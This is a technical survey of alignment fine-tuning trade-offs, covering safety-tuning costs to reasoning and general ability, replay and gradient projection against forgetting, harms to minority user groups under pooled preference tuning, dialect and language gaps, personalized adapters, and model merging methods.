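The loss in accuracy varies greatly between models. When Niu and colleagues tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct with DPO on safety labels, its accuracy fell from 75.4% to 62.6% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and from 63.8% to 57.8% on MMLU. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost at most one point on each. But it did not become safer overall, and its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 13.8% to 18.3%. Its small losses may only mean that it learned little from the training.

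Alignment can also reduce the math accuracy of Qwen models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) varies how strongly an added layer applies a learned reward to the base versions of two models. At the stronger setting, Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score fell from 82.2% to 65.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 57.0% to 54.7%. Both models improved on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers repeat common falsehoods.

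The choice of preference pairs also affects how much general ability a model loses. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, grouped pairs by how much the two responses differed in per-token likelihood under the starting model. Tuning on the pairs with the smallest differences lowered average general ability by 0.08 points, while tuning on a group with larger differences lowered it by 0.84 points for the same improvement on held-out preferences. Kim and colleagues argue that a model learns little from a pair if it already strongly favours the better response, and that if it strongly favours the worse one, reversing this takes a large change in the weights. They also expected more forgetting from pairs that share vocabulary with general tasks, but found no clear trend across their groups.

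### Safety training for reasoning models

Some of the largest losses come from supervised training of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples from one of two data sets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning about the request. The reasoning column in the table averages three tests of mathematics and science.

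| Model | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Each training stage undid some of the gains from the previous one. Reasoning training made the model much less safe, and DirectRefusal then lowered its reasoning accuracy below where it had started. Since every DirectRefusal example contains the same brief thought, the model may have learned to think briefly about everything. In that case, the loss would come from the data's format rather than a conflict between safety and reasoning.

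Safety training can lower a model's test scores without making it safer. LIMO32B, another reasoning model, lost eight points on the science test GPQA after training on SafeChain, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, from DeepSeek, lost only one point on GPQA. SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training on familiar text does less damage. None of these experiments used preference pairs, so they can't show whether DPO would cause similar losses.

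### Is replay enough?

Replay means including data for earlier abilities in later training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared replay with other remedies when tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. The replay run added 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback. In the table, a higher StrongReject score means greater resistance to harmful requests. The last row uses a projection method described below.

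| Training | StrongReject | IFEval (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 59.0 | 69.6 |
| DPO with weight averaging | 73.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 |
| DPO with replay | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
| DPO with projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

Replay restored most of the lost instruction following but kept only 2% of the safety gain on StrongReject. UltraFeedback rewards helpful answers, so it may have counteracted the safety data as well as protecting old skills. Mixing the two kinds of data can give better results, as Corrado and colleagues' equally sampled model showed. Weight averaging gave an intermediate result here, though a different $\alpha$ would have changed the balance.

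Replay also can't easily cover everything a model learned in pretraining. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, but this was only about 0.01% of the full pretraining corpus. Replay did worse than weight averaging on two of three tests.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, reduced forgetting by having the model generate its own replay text. They first trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. Without replay, it completely forgot the earlier tasks. When it generated examples of the old tasks and trained on them alongside each new task, it forgot nothing.

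Forgetting also depends on how a model trains on replay text. Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They did not have the model's original training data, so they used text from another developer's collection. Training the model to predict this text increased forgetting, perhaps because the model had to learn an unfamiliar kind of writing. When they instead used a Kullback–Leibler penalty to discourage changes in the model's predictions on the same text, they almost eliminated forgetting. The penalty worked equally well with text that the model generated itself.

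Even good replay fails if the model has no spare capacity. After Marek and colleagues trained a six-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Replay also protects only what its data covers. *Replay on Demand* (2026) increases replay when the model's loss on old text rises, but notes that this method cannot respond to forgetting that does not show up in the available text. Both studies used ordinary language training. A more direct test for sequential DPO would be replaying some first-stage preference pairs during the second stage. Bhandari and colleagues did not try this.

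### Projecting updates away from existing skills

Projection methods are meant to protect old skills by removing part of each update. The method in the last row of the table above computes gradients on small sets of general data, then removes any component of the safety gradient that lies along them. PCGrad removes a component only when two gradients conflict, but this method always removes it, so it also discards changes that would have helped the old skills.

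The general gradients change as the model trains. When Sun and colleagues recomputed them every five steps on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model scored 3.35% on SimpleQA, a hard test of factual recall. When they computed the gradients only once, it scored 1.50%, about the same as with no projection.

The headline measure exaggerates the overall benefit. It averages relative changes over ten tests, so the Llama model's rise on SimpleQA from 1.90% to 3.05% counts as a 61% gain. The individual test scores in the table are better evidence, and they still show a good balance between safety and general ability.

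Niu and colleagues instead use null-space projection, which works with the inputs to each layer. If the columns of a matrix $K$ are a layer's inputs on general tasks, the weight change $\Delta$ must satisfy $\Delta K=0$, the condition of zero interference activation described earlier. To enforce this, they compute the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$ and keep only those with eigenvalues near zero, which are directions in which general-task inputs have almost no component. If the columns of $\hat U$ are these eigenvectors, multiplying the gradient by $\hat U\hat U^\top$ confines the update to those directions.

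For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and every general input is a multiple of $(1,1)$. The unused direction is $(1,-1)$, so projection turns a gradient of $(4,0)$ into $(2,-2)$. A step along this gradient doesn't change the output for $(1,1)$, because $2-2=0$. It still changes the output for a safety input of $(1,0)$, but only half as much as it would without projection.

In practice, few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the protection is approximate. Niu and colleagues treated eigenvalues below a small cutoff as zero and built $K$ from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code. They trained with GRPO, using rewards from a safety classifier rather than preference pairs. Llama3-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 7.5% to 0.2%. Its GSM8K score rose from 75.4% to 76.4%, but its win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 2.9 points.

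The DPO runs are not a fair baseline for this result because their training method and reward also differ, so Niu and colleagues ran GRPO without projection. This made the models safer but damaged their general abilities. Adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty protected those abilities but severely reduced safety. Projection largely avoided both problems.

Projection still trades off general ability against safety. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved but safety declined, because protecting more inputs leaves fewer directions in which the weights can move. The choice of examples also matters. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, protecting only a helpfulness gradient did little for factual recall, and protecting only a truthfulness gradient lowered the instruction-following score.

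## Which user groups lose when everyone shares one tuned model?

Preference data usually comes from many people, who often disagree about which response is better. Developers commonly pool this data and tune one shared model on it. Some users may then gain less than others (unequal gain), and some may get worse answers than before tuning (absolute harm).

### When 80% prefer one response and 20% prefer another

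Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and 80% of annotators always prefer A while 20% always prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model has a single reward for each response, so it can fit these choices only by setting $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$ to 0.8, which makes the reward gap $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The gap would be the same if every annotator mildly preferred A and chose it four times out of five, so the rewards can't be used to tell a divided population from an inconsistent one.

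The exact solution for RLHF and DPO multiplies the odds of A over B by $4^{1/\beta}$. If the starting model gives each response half the time, tuning has the following effect:

| $\beta$ | Majority gets A (%) | Minority gets B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 94.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 99.9999 | 0.0001 |

With $\beta=1$, the model reproduces the split among the annotators. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the minority almost never gets B, the response it prefers. The minority got B half the time before tuning, so tuning leaves it worse off at all three settings.

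Now suppose there is a third response, C, that nobody likes, and the model starts by giving all three equally often. Each group values its favourite at 1, the other group's favourite at 0.6 and C at 0, so both groups start with an average value of 0.53. If the tuned model always gives A, the majority's average rises to 1 and the minority's to 0.6. The minority is better off in absolute terms, but it gains only 14% as much as it would have from a specialist that always gives B.

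When A and B are the only responses, no shared model can satisfy both groups unless the prompt shows which group the user belongs to. If the model gives A with probability $p$, the majority gets its favourite with probability $p$ and the minority with probability $1-p$. These add up to 1, but satisfying both groups would require a total of 2. Using a larger model or removing gradient conflicts would not help, because raising the probability of one group's favourite lowers the probability of the other's. If the prompt does identify the group, the model can give A to one group and B to the other, and the only remaining danger is interference through shared weights.

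### Which group does a pooled reward favour?

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by Borda count if there is unlimited data and annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that annotators prefer it to another response.

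This rule does not always favour the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average win rate is 70%. The learned reward is therefore highest for B, although most annotators prefer A. If the data included only A and B, A would have the higher reward. Which group the model favours can thus depend on which responses the developer collects.

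Annotators also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% in this example pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Comparisons record which response a person prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns not to mention the grants. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and that mentioning the grants makes each of them worse off by 1 unit and each low-income student better off by 20. The average benefit of mentioning the grants is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. If low-income students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4, and leaving the grants out would be better. The students would make the same choices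 in both cases, so those choices alone cannot show which policy is better.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They also find that pooling works well when differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. In that case, the learned reward normally ranks responses by average benefit. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because people disagree much more about one response than about the other.

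Researchers still debate how much average benefit RLHF loses this way. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines whether comparisons contain enough information to achieve a high average benefit across users with different preferences. A reply by Oko and colleagues, listed in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), describes RLHF in its title as "a decent utilitarian aligner". But even a high average could leave a minority badly off, as the 80/20 example shows.

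A developer can detect some disagreement without knowing who the annotators are. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number, then measured how much of the variation in rewards the responses explained. The share was 0.89 on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and 0.77 on the harmlessness half. It fell to 0.53 on the two halves together, although the model had no information about which criterion each annotator had used. A low share is a sign that people or criteria conflict, but the developer can't tell from it which users would lose.

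### A lower bound on the minority's loss

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward must fit a small group worse than a large one. If two groups' preferences differ by $\varepsilon$ and one group supplies a share $\eta$ of the data, the pooled preferences differ from that group's by $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$, because they are a weighted average. In the 80/20 example, the majority always prefers A and the minority never does, so the pooled probability of preferring A is 0.8. This is 0.8 away from the minority's preferences and 0.2 away from the majority's.

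From this distance they derive a lower bound on the "alignment gap", how much better a specialist model for the group would score than the shared model on the group's own reward. The bound rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result, but it applies only to a reward that does not depend on who is asking, and the proof assumes the reward is a linear function of fixed features. Because the bound compares the shared model with a specialist, it establishes negative transfer but not absolute harm.

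To test for harm, Chakraborty and colleagues tuned Tulu2-7B, an open model, for pairs of user groups with different preferences. They used GPT-4 as the annotator. They varied the ratio of majority to minority users and had GPT-4 compare the tuned model's answers with the untuned model's on 50 prompts. A win rate below 50% means the group did better before tuning. In the table, the win rates are averages over three pairs of groups, and the reward model's accuracy is for the first pair only.

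| Majority to minority | Reward accuracy, majority (%) | Reward accuracy, minority (%) | Win rate, majority (%) | Win rate, minority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.0 | 45.4 |

At a ratio of 10:1, the reward model ranked the minority's pairs correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A developer could easily miss this, because overall accuracy on a test set with the same 10:1 mix of users would be about 69%, the same as for the evenly balanced model.

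The win rates suggest the minority suffered absolute harm, but the evidence is weak. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about seven points. Even if the three pairs of groups count as independent tests, 45.4% is little more than one standard error below 50%. The drop in reward accuracy from 70.4% to 42.0% is much clearer, though it applies to the reward model rather than the answers users would get.

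### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose maximising the reward of whichever group is doing worst. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, first finds the groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats. In their tests with two groups, this sorted every user correctly after four rounds. During reinforcement learning, each step then updates the language model to improve the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest.

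In the 80/20 example, this method would produce each of A and B half the time. The majority would lose the whole benefit of tuning, and the minority would only return to its level before tuning. The method is more useful when a compromise exists. If both groups value some third response at 0.8, always giving that response raises both from 0.5 to 0.8.

Such compromises seem to have existed in the experiments. In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. With Tulu2-7B, MaxMin-RLHF gave average win rates of 56.6% for the first group in each pair and 57.2% for the second, so there is no sign that the majority was worse off.

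The 1:1 model's 52.9% is probably a fairer baseline for the 57.2% than the minority's 45.4% at a ratio of 10:1. The clustering experiment used equal numbers of users from each group, and no results for MaxMin-RLHF are given at any other ratio. The difference of about four points from the 1:1 model is within the error expected from so few prompts.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to DPO without training a reward model. (They shorten the name to GRPO, but the method is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation.) They calculate the DPO loss separately for each group $g$ and minimise the largest:

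$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\;L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

Every group has a weight. Each training step draws a preference pair, multiplies the weight of that pair's group by an exponential of the pair's loss, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. It then scales the model update by the group's weight. Because the algorithm draws pairs from small groups less often, a further correction keeps those groups from falling behind. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.7 and 0.4, one average step with a step size of 1 for the weights changes them to about 0.57 and 0.43. After ten steps at the same losses, the weights would be about 0.95 and 0.05.

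Ramesh and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO with a squared loss that stops the preference gap from growing without limit. Every prompt began "Opinion of people in", followed by the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each group, unlike in the 80/20 example.

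Across five seeds, the worst-group version reduced the highest loss of any country, raised the lowest accuracy, and narrowed the spread between countries. Ramesh and colleagues plot these results but don't give exact figures. Ordinary tuning also improved the model's accuracy, so the worst-group version mainly made the gains more equal.

The second and fifth groups had the lowest accuracy even before preference tuning, but they were not the groups with the least data. If the numbering follows the order in which Ramesh and colleagues list the countries, these groups are Egypt, with 570 examples, and Japan, with 712, the most of any country. China had only 309. A developer who gave extra weight to the smallest groups would have missed the two with the lowest accuracy.

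In an artificial test with two groups, giving more weight to the smaller group worked almost as well as the worst-group method when the groups differed only in size, but much worse when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. But in one variant, the squared-loss version of the worst-group method overfitted and chose worse responses than ordinary tuning.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst group can reduce average performance, and suggest a compromise between the two aims. Another danger is that a group whose members are evenly split on every pair might keep most of the weight even though further training cannot help it, because its DPO loss can never fall below 0.69. The country experiment avoided this problem by treating the most popular answer in each country as the right one, but the resulting model reflects each country's majority, so an Egyptian who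 disagrees with most other Egyptians is again in the minority.

Similar problems can arise with group relative policy optimisation, which scores each response against an average reward. Suppose one group's rewards run from 0.6 to 0.8 and another's from 0.2 to 0.4. With a pooled average, even the second group's best response scores below average, so training makes it less likely. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) instead scores each response against the rewards of its own preference group.

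### Dialects, languages and national opinions

Most of the evidence above comes from simulated users or artificial splits. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) looked for losses among real populations by testing nine released models at different stages of training. All nine had seven billion parameters and came from the Llama 2 or Mistral family. Where possible, the study separated the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of the later preference tuning.

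The dialect test used transcripts of a word game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. One player gives hints about a secret word, and the model has to guess the word from the conversation. Before any tuning, accuracy was about 5% for Llama and 8% for Mistral, with little difference between dialects. The table shows how many percentage points two versions of Mistral gained from supervised fine-tuning.

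| Model after supervised fine-tuning | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Tuning raised accuracy for every group, but Americans gained almost twice as much as Indians. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about one point before tuning to as much as 17.1 points after it. Preference tuning contributed little to this gap. When DPO turned Mistral SFT into Zephyr, accuracy rose significantly for American English. When reinforcement learning on GPT-4's feedback turned OpenChat into Starling, no change was significant, though Nigerian English had the largest drop.

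The clearest absolute harm was in Bengali. On TyDiQA, which tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a short passage, all four finished chat models did worse in Bengali than the models they started from. Scores fell by 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% for Zephyr, 8.2% for Tülu 2 and 0.8% for Starling, though Starling's decline is small enough to be noise. Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine languages tested, while Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most. On a separate reading test, no model declined significantly in any language.

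Ryan and colleagues trace these differences to the supervised data. About 13% of Tülu's examples were in languages other than English, although its developers had intended an English data set. Only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali. Zephyr's data was 99.9% English and contained no Bengali. The pattern looks more like a lack of data than a conflict between languages, much as the small Romanian data set limited the translation models described earlier. Researchers would have to tune one model on preference pairs in several languages and compare it with models tuned on each language alone to measure negative transfer from multilingual preference tuning.

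Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before tuning, Llama's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion. After tuning, Llama 2 Chat's were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The gap in favor of American opinion also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 points relative to China. It did not change significantly relative to Germany or Australia. These relative measures show that agreement changed unequally, but agreement with Nigerians could still have risen if agreement with Americans rose more.

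Tuning a language model with a biased reward model does not always make the language model biased in the same way. Ryan and colleagues used Starling's reward model to score answers to 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. The resulting ranking of countries closely matched a 2017 survey of Americans, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But the language model tuned with that reward barely reflected the ranking and stayed close to other models based on Mistral, probably because such questions rarely came up during preference tuning and the reward had few chances to change the answers. A low reward score for one group is therefore a warning sign, but researchers need to test the tuned model to find out whether users are affected.

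### Do the differences persist in newer models?

Later studies still find differences between groups, but most do not isolate preference tuning as the cause. An exception is *Aligning to What?* (2025), which tested models based on Llama 3 for covert bias, meaning prejudice that appears in a model's reactions to a way of speaking rather than in open statements about a group. The bias was already present after pretraining, and RLHF did not meaningfully reduce or increase it, whichever training method, data set or base model the researchers used. This agrees with Ryan and colleagues' finding that preference tuning had a smaller effect than the stages before it.

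*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six newer models continue a text. Every model assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard American English, even when the text was in African American English. The results varied more when the models had to choose between the two continuations. Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose African American English 63.4% of the time. All six are finished models, so the results do not show which stage of training caused the preference. To examine an earlier point where bias could enter, *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compares the scores that ten reward models give to standard American English and to five dialects.

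Differences between languages also remain, at least in open models. In *Where's Waldo?* (2026), the information needed to answer a question was available in only one language. Changing the language of the question changed how often open models gave the supported answer. The gap was 12.1% for Qwen-3, 15.9% for Llama-3.1 and, at its largest, 18.2% for Aya-Expanse, even though its developers trained it on many languages. Closed commercial models showed little or no gap. Their result is weak evidence about preference tuning, but it shows that one shared model can serve speakers of several languages about equally well on some tasks.

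### One model, or an adapter for each user?

If users want different answers to the same prompt, the system needs some way to tell them apart. A developer can add user information to a shared model's prompt, train a LoRA adapter for each user, or train adapters that share one part.

| Arrangement | Can it give two users different answers? | Data it learns from | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
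| One shared model | Only if the prompt reveals who is asking | Everyone's | Groups with unusual preferences |
| Shared model conditioned on the user | Yes | Everyone's | Users whom the description fits badly |
| Separate adapters | Yes | Each user's own | Users with little data |
| Partly shared adapters | Yes, within limits | Everyone's for the shared part, each user's own for the rest | Users who need unusual changes |

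The simplest change is to condition the model on the user's group, as Ramesh and colleagues do by including country names in their prompts. When users do not state their group, a model can try to infer their preferences from earlier choices. All users still share the same weights, so interference remains possible.

Separate adapters remove both the conflict and the interference, but each one learns from much less data. Suppose 60% of comparisons in a small group favour short answers, compared with 50% in a large group. If the small group has only 25 comparisons, its own estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Pooling them with 975 comparisons from the large group gives an estimate of about 50%, which has little random error but is 10 points too low, so the two approaches are about equally inaccurate. The standard error of the group's own estimate would fall to 2.4 points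 with 400 comparisons, making a separate adapter better, and rise to 15 points with ten, making pooling better.

Pooling the groups' data or separating it makes little difference to the large group. Pooling shifts that group's estimate by a quarter of a point, and separation leaves it with 975 of the 1,000 comparisons. Nearly all of the harm from either approach falls on the small group.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, try to reduce this trade-off with partly shared adapters. Ordinary LoRA adapters would give each user $i$ a separate pair of matrices, $B_i$ and $A_i$. The paper's method shares one matrix $B$ across users and trains a separate $A_i$ for each, so the change to a layer's weights is $BA_i$. Everyone's data helps determine $B$, which sets the directions in which the layer's output can move, while $A_i$ controls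 how far it moves along each direction for that user. The method trains reward models, each of which then guides the tuning of a language model for one user.

Sharing $B$ provably reduces the amount of data needed from each user, roughly in line with the number of values to be learned. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer and a LoRA rank of 8, sharing $B$ among 100 users reduces the trainable values per user from 65,536 to about 33,100. That saving is small compared with the one from using LoRA at all, and for a square matrix, sharing $B$ can at most halve the number of trainable values per user.

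The shared part also introduces an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose the adapters have rank 1, nine users need the output to move in one direction, and a tenth needs a change of the same size at right angles to it. The best shared $B$ serves the nine perfectly and the tenth not at all. A separate adapter could have served the tenth user, given enough comparisons. The mathematical bound for an individual user includes a term for how badly the shared directions fit that person, and Liu and colleagues show that this error grows as users' preferences become more diverse. The bound on the average over users has no such term, so here too one person could lose even when the average is good.

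In the experiment, reward models predicted which of two summaries a particular annotator would prefer. With Llama-3 8B, reward models with partly shared adapters were right 74.65% of the time, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J 6B, an older model, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. These gains in prediction accuracy are small, and they do not show that users would get better summaries.

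The choice of annotators also leaves the main question open. Liu and colleagues used the five people who had made the most comparisons, and limited the data from each to balance the set. Sharing should help most when a user has made only a few comparisons, and this experiment had no such users. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the size of the minority, but they measured only the effect of pooling, not how well a specialist model would do with the same shrinking data. A better test would use 10, 100 and then 1,000 comparisons from each user under all four arrangements, and report the result for the worst-served user as well as the average.

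## Do gains from separate adapters survive merging?

Separate LoRA adapters keep tasks from interfering with one another during training. Interference can return when the developer merges the adapters into one model, because the weights used for each task then include the changes made for the others.

### Summing or averaging the weight changes

Merging adds the specialists' weight changes to the starting model. With two specialists, the merged weights are

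$$W=W_0+\lambda_1\,\Delta W_1+\lambda_2\,\Delta W_2$$

Whether it is better to add two specialists' changes (coefficients of 1) or average them (coefficients of ½) depends on how much the changes overlap. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. A mathematics specialist moves the first weight to 1, and a coding specialist moves the second to 1. If neither task depends on the other's weight, the sum (1, 1) keeps both gains in full, while the average (0.5, 0.5) makes only half of each change. Now suppose both specialists moved the same weight from 0 to 1 because both tasks needed the same improvement. The sum overshoots to 2, while the average gives the correct value of 1.

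### Why averaging LoRA factors goes wrong

A LoRA adapter stores its weight change as a product $BA$. Averaging the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately, then multiplying, gives

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2}=\tfrac14\big(B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1\big)$$

Each adapter's own change shrinks to a quarter of its size, and two cross terms appear that belong to neither adapter. Take two rank-1 adapters:

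$$B_1A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B_2A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging the products and averaging the factors give, in that order,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

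For the input (1, 0), the first adapter changes the output by (1, 0), and the second does nothing. Averaging the products changes the output by (0.5, 0), half the intended effect. Averaging the factors changes it by (0.25, 0.25), so half of the change is in the second coordinate, which neither adapter changes for this input.

Averaging the factors can even erase an update that both adapters share. If one adapter has factors $B$ and $A$ and the other has $-B$ and $-A$, their products are identical because $(-B)(-A)=BA$, but the averaged factors are zero.

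Averaging the products avoids these problems but needs more storage. *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the average of $M$ adapters of rank $R$ can have a rank as high as $MR$. The average in the example has rank 2, so a rank-1 adapter cannot hold it. Developers can store the average in a larger adapter or add it to the full weights.

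Merging even one adapter into the full weights can change a model's answers. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 fine-tuned models before and after merging, using base weights in the 16-bit format bf16. The two versions gave the same answer on 92.4% to 99.1% of test prompts. Rounding probably explains some of the differences. In bf16 the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. An update that spreads many tiny changes across the model can partly disappear this way, which could be mistaken for interference.

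*Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) attributes the poor results of LoRA merging mainly to large differences in the size of the adapters' updates. Training the specialists for longer also makes merging harder. Horoi and colleagues found that, with most merging methods, merged LoRA adapters for image recognition did best after only 128 training steps, at about 65–67% accuracy. They also found that further training hurt LoRA merges more than merges of fully tuned models. However, a progressive training strategy in *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) raised the average accuracy of merged LLaMA-2-7B adapters from 47.2% to 58.5% under one simple merging rule.

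### TIES merging and rewarded soups

TIES merging, which Yadav and colleagues proposed in 2023, is meant to keep the specialists' weight changes from cancelling each other out. It sets the smallest entries of each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total.

Suppose the task vectors are (6, 1, 0.1) and (−2, 3, 0.2), and TIES keeps the two largest entries of each. The entries for the first weight have opposite signs, but 6 − 2 is positive, so TIES uses only the 6. The second weight gets the average of 1 and 3, and the third does not change. The result is (6, 2, 0), whereas plain averaging would give (2, 2, 0.15). TIES therefore preserves the first task's full change to the first weight and discards the second task's change to it.

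Rewarded soups (Ramé et al., 2023) combine models tuned for different objectives rather than different tasks. The developer tunes one specialist per reward from the same starting model, then takes a weighted average of the specialists' weights. Raising the coefficient on the harmlessness specialist, for example, should make the merged model more cautious without retraining. Scalarisation needs a new training run for each set of reward weights. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) lists this kind of interpolation among the main uses of merging in alignment.

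A soup can miss good compromises because it always lies on the straight line between the specialists. Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$. The helpfulness specialist ends at (0, 0), and moving to $(x, y)$ lowers the helpfulness reward by $x^2+9y^2$. The harmlessness specialist ends at (1, 1), and moving to $(x, y)$ lowers the harmlessness reward by $9(x-1)^2+(y-1)^2$. An equal soup at (0.5, 0.5) lowers each reward by 2.5. The point (0.9, 0.1) lowers each by only 0.9, because each weight stays close to the best value for the objective that is more sensitive to it. Joint tuning on the sum of the two rewards could find this point, but no soup of these specialists can reach it. If both objectives had the same curvature, the soups would include all the best compromises.

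### Merging after training on verifiable rewards

Zhu and colleagues compared joint tuning, sequential tuning and merging on the same four tasks: mathematics, science, coding and logic puzzles. They used two reasoning models from DeepSeek, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models using GRPO with verifiable rewards and supervised training on worked solutions from stronger models, but didn't use preference pairs.

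The sequential runs went from mathematics to science, coding and finally logic. For merging, Zhu and colleagues trained a specialist for each task and summed or averaged the four weight changes. The table shows the average improvement over the starting model, in percentage points, across six tests. In the specialist row, the results for each task come from the specialist trained on it.

| Training | GRPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 7B | Supervised, 1.5B | Supervised, 7B |
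|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | +9.3 | +6.5 | +5.5 | +3.8 |
| Joint | +8.9 | +5.6 | +5.2 | +4.7 |
| Sequential | +10.2 | +7.5 | −8.3 | −11.7 |
| Merged by averaging | +6.1 | +2.5 | −8.7 | −16.0 |
| Merged by summing | +6.6 | +3.3 | −9.2 | −16.4 |
| Merged with TIES | +8.0 | +5.1 | – | – |
| Summed, then trained further | +10.7 | +8.0 | – | – |

At 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the summed GRPO models kept 94.2% and 95.1% of the specialists' average score, which Zhu and colleagues describe as largely preserving the gains. But the starting models already had 80% and 90% of that score. The summed models kept 71% of the specialists' improvement at 1.5 billion parameters (6.6 of 9.3 points) and 51% at 7 billion (3.3 of 6.5). Merging with TIES kept 86% and 78% of the improvement.

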